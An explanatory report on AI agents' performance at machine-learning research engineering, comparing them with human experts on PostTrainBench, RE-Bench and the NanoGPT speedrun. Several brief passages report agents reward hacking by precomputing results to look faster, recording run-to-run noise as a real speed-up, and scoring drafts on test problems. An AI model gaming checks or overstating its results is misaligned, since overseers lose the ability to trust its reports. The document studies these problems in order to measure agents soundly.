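# How well AI agents do machine-learning research engineering, and what that means for safety research

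## Research engineering, AI agents and how they are compared with people

Research engineering is the practical part of machine-learning research: building code and datasets, running experiments, finding out why they broke, and improving the results. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Since 2024, several research groups have also given it to AI agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools that let them write code, run it and act on the results. Some of these groups gave the same tasks to human experts. RE-Bench, for example, has seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each. A measure called the time horizon expresses an agent's ability as the length of task it can complete.

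AI companies already have plans that depend on this ability. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI wrote that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern". This system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) explained would set its own research questions and need less supervision. OpenAI adds that such a system could also do safety research. Outsiders cannot rerun a company's internal measurements, so they have to rely largely on public tests, whose results depend heavily on how the tests are designed.

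### One small project, from question to result

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days. They described a loop of thinking of a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result, often with smaller loops inside when a bug or an unexpected number turned up. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) split the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and listed more than sixty tasks under them.

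A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them using data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Post-training refines the base model for use, for example by showing it worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs (reinforcement learning). Both stages run on specialised chips called GPUs, and one GPU running for one hour is a GPU-hour. Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Even ten thousand GPUs running for thirty days would use 7.2 million GPU-hours.

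In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave an agent ten hours on one H100, a GPU that rents for about $2.50 to $3 an hour, and published a condensed log of what it did. They made the first decision themselves by choosing the question, which was how far post-training can improve Gemma-3-4B, a small base model from Google, on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Choosing the question is a part of research that falls outside research engineering.

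From there the agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, worked alone. It first tested the base model, which solved none of 20 problems. It then searched the web for training data, chose supervised fine-tuning, and wrote a training script with a filter to remove examples that resembled the test problems. The first run used 203,178 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and training finished. The testing program then crashed because a configuration file was missing. The agent read the error, downloaded the file and got a score of 28.7%. A last round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The work took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for using Claude.

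Nearly everything in that log is research engineering, including the script, the filter, the timed-out run and the missing file. Owen's interviewees distinguished three kinds: prototype engineering, which produces a first working version of an experiment; performance engineering, which makes existing code faster or reduces its memory use; and debugging, which is part of both. Managing training runs on large clusters is a separate job, though interviewees who work on small experiments barely mentioned it. Choosing supervised fine-tuning over some other method is a borderline case, since it takes some research judgement as well as engineering skill.

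This project involved little analysis. The agent saw a number go up and trained some more. Most research requires someone to ask whether a gain came from the idea or from chance, what explains it, and which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed how much a project depends on its initial planning, though by their descriptions planning takes little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. An agent that could do only the engineering might therefore take over most of a researcher's hours but few of the decisions that make a project worth doing. One interviewee doubted that an agent could take over even those hours, because researchers need to write the code themselves to understand an experiment well enough to see why it goes wrong.

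The final score in such a project should come from a held-out test, one not used in developing the solution. Otherwise a model can do well by having memorised the answers. Rank and colleagues forbade training on the test data and had another language model check for it. Still, the log shows the agent scoring its intermediate models on 150 HumanEval problems, so it could compare versions before submitting one. This is a much smaller leak than training on the answers, but it tends to inflate the final score slightly.

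### The model and the software around it

An agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a scaffold (also called a harness), which is the software that turns the text into action. The scaffolds that Rank and colleagues tested all repeat the same loop. The scaffold passes the model everything relevant so far, the model writes a request such as "run this script", and the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the text that the model receives next. The scaffold also supplies instructions and search tools, and it compresses the history when a session grows too long for the model.

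The choice of scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. On the full set of PostTrainBench tasks, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI, but 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. Doing no training would have scored 7.5%. The OpenCode figure comes from a single run, so the exact gap is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with OpenCode and with its maker's scaffold. Still, a low score can clearly result from the scaffold, so a claim that a model can or cannot do a task is really about the model together with a particular scaffold.

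### Choices in a comparison with people

Researchers comparing agents with people need to set up the human side as carefully as the agent's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) sensibly recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. It also recommends a representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education. That sample may suit a test of general reasoning, but most adults cannot train a language model, so an agent that beat them at it would show very little.

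Tests of research engineering use specialists. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation organisation METR, recruited professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. Their results or completion times form the human baseline that agents have to match. These professionals are good, but METR (2026) has since pointed out that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster.

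Prior knowledge can affect how long people take on a task more than skill does. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises reading a "two-hour task" as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. The figure is too high, perhaps by a lot, for judging whether an agent can replace a colleague who has been there three years.

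Human data are also scarce, because experts are expensive. On the longer tasks, Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts, of which 286 succeeded, and computed task times from the successes alone. METR says it excluded the failures because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if some failed because the task was hard, the recorded times are too short. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 and relied on estimates for the rest.

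The comparison also depends on the budget, which is the time, computation or money that each side may spend. METR (2026) uses two curves, where *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) is the score an agent reaches after spending *x* and *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) is the score a human reaches. METR judges that on most current tasks the agent's curve rises early and flattens while the human's keeps climbing, so the curves cross. In an invented example, an agent and an engineer each try to shorten a training program's running time. The engineer costs $150 an hour and the agent $15, both including computation.

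| Budget for each side | Agent's saving | Engineer's saving | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6% | 1% | Agent |
| 8 hours | 8% | 9% | Engineer |
| 32 hours | 10% | 20% | Engineer |
| $1,200 (80 agent hours, 8 engineer hours) | 11% | 9% | Agent |
| $4,800 (320 agent hours, 32 engineer hours) | 12% | 20% | Engineer |

The engineer's and the agent's abilities stay the same from row to row. The agent looks far better in a two-hour test because the engineer is still reading the code, but only half as good as the engineer in a 32-hour test. The eight-hour row and the $1,200 row describe the same day of the engineer's work, but the winner changes because equal money buys the agent ten times as many hours. Whether time or money is the better unit depends on the decision being made. A laboratory choosing between salaries and computing bills would compare by money, while time matters more to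 someone with a deadline.

One can also fix the score and compare the cost of reaching it. If the agent reaches a 9% saving after 16 hours for $240, and the engineer reaches the same saving for $1,200, the agent is five times cheaper. If the agent never reaches a 20% saving, there is no cost ratio at that score. The same agent would then be five times cheaper than an engineer at one score and unable to match what an engineer does in a week on the same task.

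An agent can use its budget for one long attempt or several short ones. Under a best-of-*k* rule, it makes *k* separate attempts within the total budget and only the best one counts, so 32 hours might become four attempts of eight hours. People seldom get this option, and a person who starts over still remembers the first try. Best-of-*k* is a sensible way to use a cheap agent if somebody can tell which attempt is best. That is hard to do without an automatic check. METR cites 2024 work by Brown and colleagues in which the common methods of picking the best attempt stopped improving after several hundred samples.

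The last choice is how to score the work. Many tests use an automatic score, such as running time or accuracy. They often normalise it so that the starting solution counts as 0 and a strong reference solution as 1, which lets researchers average across different tasks. Automatic scores take little effort to produce and are repeatable, but they restrict a test to problems that somebody has already reduced to one number. METR (2026) concedes that many parts of AI research do not have that form. Expert judges can assess whether an experiment answers its question or whether a colleague would accept the code, but they are slow and disagree with each other.

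### Safety research as machine-learning research

Empirical AI safety research uses experiments to test training methods, evaluations, or ways of inspecting a model's inner workings. Mathematical theory and policy analysis are also safety work, but they involve little research engineering. Much of the field is empirical, partly because of what researchers currently mean by alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour, which experimenters can measure.

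The daily work of safety research looks much like the Gemma project. If the Python exercises are replaced with dangerous requests and well-judged refusals, the project tests whether the model will refuse new dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. The training script hardly changes, and the run can still time out or fail because a configuration file is missing. So evidence about agents' engineering on ordinary machine-learning tasks bears on safety research, even when the tasks have nothing to do with safety.

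Engineering skill carries over less well to judging whether a model is safe. A computer can test whether a Python function works, but no program can settle whether a model is safe, and the answer can change with the test conditions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training based on human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when models worked as agents instead of in chat. A team that had tested only in chat could have done all its engineering correctly and still wrongly reported that the model was safe.

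Evidence on agents needs to show how much research engineering people can delegate to them and how far people can trust the results. To measure delegation, Epoch AI proposes a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing to a task, and at 3 it does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI says the ratings are subjective, but the scale does at least distinguish AI that helps a person with a task from AI that replaces them.

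All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability said that somebody has to inspect an unreliable AI's work, and that the inspection may cancel out the savings. METR's note on metrics includes a formula from Erol and colleagues for the expected cost of one correct result, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success. An agent that charges $20 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $80 per success, provided that successes are obvious. If a $150-an-hour engineer needs an hour to check each attempt, the cost per success rises to $680 ($170 divided by 0.25), which is still well below the $1,200 that the engineer would cost for a full day on the task. At a success rate of 10%, it rises to $1,700, and it would be cheaper for the engineer to do the task alone. This calculation assumes that an hour of checking catches every failure, which is reasonable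 when the task is to make a program run faster but not when it is to establish that a model is safe.

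## Agents and human experts on the same tasks for the same hours

In *RE-Bench* (2025), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR gave human experts and AI agents the same seven research-engineering problems and compared their scores after equal amounts of time. METR released the benchmark in November 2024, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted the paper the following year. The researchers reasoned that if agents do much worse than experts who have the same resources, the agents probably cannot take over the experts' research. Matching the experts would not show that agents can take over, because an agent that does well on seven short problems might still fail at most of what a researcher does.

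The agents in the original study ran on OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are now out of date. The human results have stayed useful for longer, and Google DeepMind was still comparing its models with them in late 2025.

### Seven problems that a computer can score

METR calls each problem an environment. Each participant, human or AI, gets a starting solution that runs and a machine with one to six H100 GPUs, and tries to improve the solution as much as possible.

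| Environment | Task |
|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing the model it produces |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a faster GPU kernel, which is a small program that runs directly on the chip |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with a corrupted embedding table (the part that turns pieces of text into numbers) |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict good settings for a larger one |
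| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that fills in missing words, using only a short list of permitted operations |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to answer questions |
| Scaffolding for Rust CodeContest | Write a scaffold with which a language model can solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust |

In Optimize LLM Foundry, the participant receives a script that fine-tunes a language model on four H100s. The script is slow partly because of how it loads data, the numerical precision it uses and some unnecessary preprocessing. The participant can change any of this, but the finished model's weights must be almost the same as those the original script produces, and the scoring program checks the difference.

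That rule excludes some obvious remedies. For example, a larger batch size has the model process more examples before each weight update, which makes better use of the chips but also changes the resulting weights. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on Nova 2.0 Lite that made this mistake. The agent raised the batch size, failed the check on the weights, and found a valid speed-up only after more trial and error.

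One environment measures seconds and another measures a model's prediction error, so METR puts all results on a common scale:

normalised score = (*s* − *s*<sub>start</sub>) / (*s*<sub>ref</sub> − *s*<sub>start</sub>)

Here *s* is the participant's result, *s*<sub>start</sub> is the starting solution's result, and *s*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference solution's result. The reference is hard to match because METR had an expert work on it for much longer than eight hours, but a solution that beats it scores above 1.

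Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the fine-tuning script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 seconds for the human reference solution. Calculating the score directly from these times gives (300 − 47) / (300 − 94), or 1.23. A script that ran in 168 seconds would score 0.64.

The score depends on the choice of unit. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the running time counts the same, Gemini's 47 seconds would score 1.60. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human baseline score. Neither calculation gives that figure, although the agent's script did run in half the time of the reference. An average over several environments depends on choices like this, so small differences between averages mean little.

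### The 61 experts

METR recruited 61 people with professional machine-learning experience. According to METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), they came from its staff's professional networks, applicants for its research jobs, and its outreach to graduate students. METR matched them to problems in their areas of expertise. They worked in nearly the same environment as the agents, and METR let them use language models. The human baseline therefore shows how experts performed with the AI assistance available in 2024, and they would presumably do better with current models.

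The human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, about ten per environment. Wijk and colleagues report that 82% of the attempts (about 58) scored above zero and 24% (about 17) matched or beat the reference solution. The average score after eight hours was 0.64. The problems were evidently feasible in a day, but hard enough that about 13 attempts by qualified people ended with no improvement.

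METR asked the experts to reach a good score within two hours and the best possible score by the eighth hour, and it recorded both. METR has since acknowledged that these goals can conflict, because a small fix that raises the score quickly may not lead to further gains, and an approach planned for all eight hours may show little improvement after two. The experts might have scored higher at either point if they had aimed only for that one.

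### Splitting 32 hours into attempts

The comparison covers total budgets of up to 32 hours, but no expert worked that long. Under the best-of-*k* rule, METR took the best result from four different experts' eight-hour attempts (*k* = 4) and counted it as what a person could do in 32 hours. For 16 hours, it took the better of two attempts (*k* = 2).

Agents can divide the same budget into much shorter attempts. Wijk and colleagues tried several lengths, including 30 minutes and two hours. A 32-hour budget allows 64 attempts of 30 minutes each. After a little experimentation, METR used 30-minute attempts when it later tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For OpenAI's o1, it used two-hour attempts whenever the budget was two hours or more.

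Short attempts suit an agent that usually fails but sometimes finds something excellent. If *p* is the probability that one attempt finds an excellent solution, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of producing an excellent solution in each half-hour attempt. Over 64 attempts, which take 32 hours, its chance of producing at least one is 96%. If it spent those 32 hours on four eight-hour attempts, each attempt would need a 56% chance of success to match that. An agent that makes most of its progress early and then gets stuck will not come close to 56%, so it does better by starting again.

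Models of that period commonly got stuck. In METR's tests, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly failed to debug its own code, and METR thought it would probably have scored higher if it had started over. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that the slightly older DeepSeek-V3 sometimes repeated the same failing action a very large number of times.

For people, the same calculation favors longer attempts. After half an hour, somebody who has never seen the code is probably still reading it, so *p* is close to zero and even 64 attempts would achieve very little. People need the first hours to understand the problem, and each new person has to repeat that work. The longest attempts METR collected lasted eight hours, and the experts might have done even better with more time.

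The best result from four experts could understate or overstate what one expert would do in 32 hours. It could understate it because one person could spend three more days building on the first day's work, while the four work separately. It could overstate it because the best result often comes from the strongest of the four, and an average expert might never match it. METR acknowledges only that its method may not accurately represent long human attempts.

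In most of the environments, the agent can find its best attempt by running the scoring program. The Scaling Law Experiment hides the score, so an agent can't tell which of its predictions is best. An evaluator who takes the highest of 64 scores may therefore credit a lucky guess as skill. METR left this environment out of its DeepSeek evaluations for that reason, and Google DeepMind later used the average score for it instead of the maximum.

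### Agents ahead at two hours, experts ahead at 32

Wijk and colleagues found that the order of agents and experts depended on the budget:

| Total budget | Human result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Expert's score two hours into an attempt | Best agents scored 4 times as high |
| 8 hours | Expert's score at the end of an attempt | Experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | Best of four experts | Experts scored twice as high |

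These ratios compare normalised scores, which measure improvement over the starting solution. A ratio of four can describe a fairly small difference when both scores are low. In the fine-tuning example, scores of 0.1 and 0.4 would correspond to running times of about 279 and 218 seconds, both far from the reference solution's 94 seconds.

The agents led early because they were fast. Wijk and colleagues report that agents generated and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people did. An agent could try several ideas before an expert had finished reading the code. Most of the agents' submissions scored close to zero, but they made so many that even a small share of good ones was enough to beat people who had only just started.

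The agents' speed gave them less of an advantage as the time budget grew. They spent their additional hours mostly on more attempts of the same kind, each starting without anything learned in the one before. The experts, at least up to the eighth hour, kept building on what they already understood. Human scores were also still rising quickly at the largest time budgets, where extra time meant adding more experts and keeping the best result. That part of the rise comes from variation among experts and is weak evidence of how fast one person improves.

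On one problem, Optimize a Kernel, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution that ran faster than any the nine human experts had produced. The two solutions were different, and at least one was a custom kernel in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. Writing kernels requires specialised knowledge that many good machine-learning engineers never need, while a language model may have been trained on a great deal of text about it. A kernel is also easy to time and to check for correctness. The task therefore probably favours agents more than most research does.

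The kernel result makes the averages harder to interpret. An agent that beats every expert on one problem and makes no progress on another can have the same average score as a person who does moderately well on both. A laboratory could benefit greatly from using the agent on the first kind of problem but would waste money using it on the second.

### How far the result extends

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the environments are smaller than ordinary research engineering projects, with clearer objectives and faster feedback. All of this helps an agent that depends on making many quick attempts. If each idea took two days of training to test, being able to write the next one in a minute would help little. Most research also has no scoring program to pick the one good solution out of 64, so somebody would have to read them.

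METR also says the results might understate what agents can do, because running a model costs very little compared with paying an expert, so a user could give an agent much more than 32 hours for the same money. Better scaffolds might help too. Both points are reasonable, though neither addresses the objection about quick feedback, and later results have largely confirmed that these scores were well below what agents could reach.

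The experts were also new to the problems. METR had matched them by field, but none had spent months working with the code, as a laboratory engineer usually has. METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers showed how much this familiarity can matter. An engineer who had written the fine-tuning script would know within minutes which parts took the most time. RE-Bench therefore compares an agent with a skilled newcomer rather than an experienced colleague, a distinction that is especially important for its two-hour result.

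RE-Bench has only seven environments, so a model that happens to do very badly on one of them drops noticeably in the ranking. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it did worse than other models on RE-Bench but best on METR's measure of task length. The LessWrong post *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* pointed out the discrepancy, and one reply advised against reading much into the RE-Bench result because the sample was so small.

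Some smaller problems also affect the scores. The budget is in clock time, so a model's score can depend on how fast its host generates text. METR discarded runs that ended in server errors, but it notes that careless agents may have caused some of those errors, in which case the remaining runs overstate how well agents do. It also read some runs by hand, because agents occasionally reward hack, for instance by storing results in advance to make their code appear faster.

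### Later models on the same problems

On RE-Bench, the weaker models of 2025 still did clearly worse than most human experts. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 with eight hours per problem did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile, so roughly three quarters of the experts did better in the same time. METR placed DeepSeek-R1 at the 28th percentile with 16 hours. Each model needed 16 hours to do roughly as well as o1 did in one hour.

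Amazon's models had trouble producing solutions that worked at all. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working on Fix Embedding. From a series of error messages, it correctly worked out that the damaged model had 13 layers, not the 12 the agent had assumed, and embeddings 1,600 numbers wide, not 768. It then submitted a repaired model that crashed the scoring program, apparently without testing it from start to finish. Amazon's researchers write that the agent "prioritized rapid iteration over exhaustive debugging", which understates the failure. METR read full transcripts from six environments and rescored the solutions. All of them either failed to work or did substantially worse than the reference.

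Amazon's later test of Nova 2.0 Lite, published in January 2026, had similar results. In Fix Embedding, the agent tried to copy weights from a small model into a larger one and did not fix the error caused by their mismatched dimensions. In Restricted Architecture MLM, it tried one design after another but overlooked the training that a valid submission needed. Krishna and colleagues describe these runs in words and give no normalised scores, which rules out a precise comparison with the experts, but the missed training shows that the agent was clearly not close to them.

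Results for other models are hard to compare because evaluators used different subsets of problems and different ways of combining attempts. METR reported in April 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had impressive abilities on a subset of RE-Bench. The LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* cites a score of about 0.24 from Anthropic's own tests, similar to the company's figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both can be true if the model did well on a few problems and poorly on the rest.

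In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind used five of the seven environments, leaving out the GPT-2 and Rust problems because they require internet access. The agent had 32 hours per problem, divided into 16 attempts of two hours. To reduce the effect of luck, the company ran 24 attempts, repeatedly drew random samples of 16, and took the best score in each sample. Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, and about the same on the other three.

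In February 2026, Google DeepMind reported average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its Deep Think mode, which lets the model reason for longer. On average, both models beat the reference solutions, on which an expert had spent far more than a day. Only about a quarter of the human attempts beat the reference solution for their problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1.27 is not directly comparable with the experts' 0.64, because the human figure is for a single eight-hour attempt, while Google DeepMind's method gives the agent the best of 16 attempts. If each human attempt had the same 24% chance of matching the reference, the best of four attempts, totaling 32 hours, would match it about 67% of the time. (The figure would be lower if the successes were concentrated in a few easy environments.) The human average for a 32-hour budget must therefore be well above 0.64, so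 any lead Gemini 3.1 Pro has over it is smaller than the gap between 1.27 and 0.64. Google DeepMind's average also leaves out two environments that the human average may include.

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench as an early warning for a model that could do all the work of any Google team working on AI capabilities, at a similar cost. It judged Gemini 3 Pro substantially below its alert threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below it. The threshold therefore appears to be well above the reference solutions' scores. A high threshold is sensible for such a narrow test, since the company uses it mainly to rule out automation while scores are low.

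Most models look worse when their scores are averaged over single attempts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page collects pass-or-fail results from the logs METR published with its time-horizon work. METR sets a pass mark to convert the scores into passes and failures.

| Model | Share of RE-Bench attempts passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
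| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Gemini 3 Pro failed about two thirds of the time here, although it matched the reference solutions on average when Google DeepMind counted the best of 16 attempts. The scaffolds and pass marks also differ, but counting only the best attempts probably explains most of the gap. The exact order of the list is unreliable because it has some odd results, such as GPT-5.3-Codex scoring below the older GPT-5.

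The jump to 97% is too large for noise alone to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every attempt without a best-of-*k* rule, so the pass-or-fail version can barely measure further improvement. RE-Bench can still distinguish weak agents from experts, as Amazon's tests show, but for the best agents it no longer shows the human advantage that METR found in 2024.

Some of the improvement might come from later models having seen the tasks in training, since Wijk and colleagues published the environments and the agents' full transcripts. METR ran its DeepSeek tests through another company's servers to keep the tasks out of DeepSeek's training data. The published scores don't show whether, or how much, such exposure affected the results.

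The normalised scores can keep rising, since a script can always run a little faster, but the human data ends at eight hours, when the experts stopped. To find out whether a current agent beats a person when both have 32 hours, somebody would have to pay experts to work on one problem for most of a week.

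## Speeding up training code: what agents and people achieve per dollar

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights), as quickly as possible. People have spent about two years speeding up its training code, so it provides data on human progress over a much longer period than RE-Bench does. The rules fix the machine (eight H100 GPUs) and the target, which is a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text (a lower loss means the model predicts the text better). Contestants may change nearly everything else, including the network's design, the low-level code and the optimiser, which is the rule for adjusting the model's weights based on its errors.

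The LessWrong post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the contest to code that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in early 2024, which took 45 minutes to reach the target. Contestants had cut this to about three minutes by January 2025. METR counts 82 records up to April 2026, when training took less than a minute and a half, about 33 times as fast as at the start.

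Some records took original research. In October 2024, the contest produced a new optimiser called Muon, which cut the training time by 21%. Developers have since used it in far larger models, such as Kimi K2. Other records came from copying a known technique or changing a single setting. The contest's ideas have also helped in Karpathy's own later project, nanochat. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy trains a model that outscores the original GPT-2 for about $73, where OpenAI's training run in 2019 cost about $43,000. The speedrun is tiny by industrial standards, but at least some of what people learn from it is useful elsewhere. (The records can also test whether agents can reproduce known results from hints, which *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* does with 19 of them.)

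### What people pay for 1%

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to illustrate a measure it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve equal improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the human achieves more on larger ones. The measure assumes that the agent's progress slows sooner than the human's, as it did in RE-Bench.

To find the crossing point, METR first needed to know how much work a given improvement takes people. It interviewed two contestants who had set 25 records between them and asked in detail about six of those. They recalled spending 142 hours on the six records, which together improved the training time by 9.8%, so each 1% took about 14.5 hours. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. One record, which improved the training time by 0.7%, took about 20 hours of looking for an idea and then only a few hours of tuning.

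METR also had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. These estimates were poor. For one small patch, the model estimated about 7 hours, while the contestant remembered 40. METR multiplied all the estimates by 1.58 (plausible range 1.07 to 2.62) to match the interviews. The corrected total is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour.

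The early records cost about $50,000 in total, or roughly $200 for each 1% cut in training time. Since early 2025, each further 1% has taken about 16 hours, or $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The totals are consistent with that price, since contestants spent about $200,000 in the later period and cut the training time by 57%, equivalent to 84 successive cuts of 1% at about $2,400 each. The price stayed surprisingly steady while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half.

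The true cost is probably higher. METR left out background thinking and conversation, which one of the two contestants estimated at about 500 hours over the year. Spread over his 18 records, that is 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 hours that the pair reported for the six records. METR also left out the time of people who tried but never set a record, the work of outside researchers whose papers the contestants used, and the contestants' computing costs, which were only $3,000 to $4,000 per person for all their records.

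### What agents achieved with $10,000

METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and trains in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once and spend up to about $10,000 on model fees and GPU time over five days. Agents tend to declare themselves finished early, so the scaffold prompted them to continue.

METR started the agents from a recent record because models have memorized older ones. In trial runs from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 used memorized improvements that contestants had made later. None of the models showed any knowledge of the records after number 78. The drawback of starting late is that some of the improvements agents find easily had probably been made already, since an AI system had produced record 72.

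Training times vary slightly from run to run, even with identical code, so an agent that keeps the best of many measurements will appear to make progress by luck alone. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an extreme case from another optimisation task. The model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly with unchanged code, and recorded a time of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. The apparent 1.4% gain was noise, but it was about as large as the real gains in METR's test.

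METR guarded against this by rerunning every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizon is zero. The other four models made real gains, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, which in either case saves roughly one second on an 85-second run.

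For Opus 4.8, the curves cross at $3,300. At $2,500 for each 1%, a person with $3,300 would be expected to achieve 3,300 / 2,500 = 1.32%, which is what the agent had achieved after spending the same amount. With $10,000, the person would be expected to reach about 4%, while the agent ended at about 1.5%.

The crossing point moves a great deal with the assumed price of human work. METR recalculated the horizons for three prices, and dividing each horizon by its price gives the improvement at which the curves cross:

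| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at crossing | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Between the two higher prices, the horizons roughly quadruple but the gains hardly change. The agents had almost stopped improving by then, so a more expensive person needs more money to catch up. At $1,000, a person overtakes both agents almost immediately. Because the human price is so uncertain, the final gains of 1% to 1.5% are better evidence of the agents' ability than the dollar horizons.

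Even those gains were only partly usable in the speedrun. Its maintainer reviewed the changes by the two best models and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to add to the shared code. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. That leaves improvements of about 0.9% and 0.5%, which people would have delivered for about $2,250 and $1,250. METR's comparison favours the agents because their horizons include the rejected changes, whereas the human curve consists entirely of records that the maintainer accepted.

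The maintainer's favourite change came from GPT-5.5, which used the timings in its training logs to find that data loading could be faster, and rewrote that code for a gain of about 0.4%. The maintainer rejected another of its changes, which stopped training part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. That works for this exact script and target but could easily break after any other change. The maintainer called much of the rest "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of a few settings.

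Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper language models would save little. If experiments account for 80% of a $10,000 run, halving the price of the model saves only $1,000. The human contestants spent much less, mostly testing ideas on a single GPU. The one with 18 records spent about $170 per record on computing. METR attributes the agents' higher spending to its own scaffold, which gave them constant access to 32 GPUs. A better scaffold would probably achieve the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that it would make them much larger.

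### Why twice the money does not give twice the gain

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, that does not mean spending another $1,000 on the agent would bring the same gain again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) explains why by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks faster than a person but can reach only the lower apples, while a person can reach all of them. Once the agent has picked the lower apples, spending more on it brings no further gain.

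In the simplest version of the model, the share of apples left on the tree is

λe<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − λ)e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub></sup>

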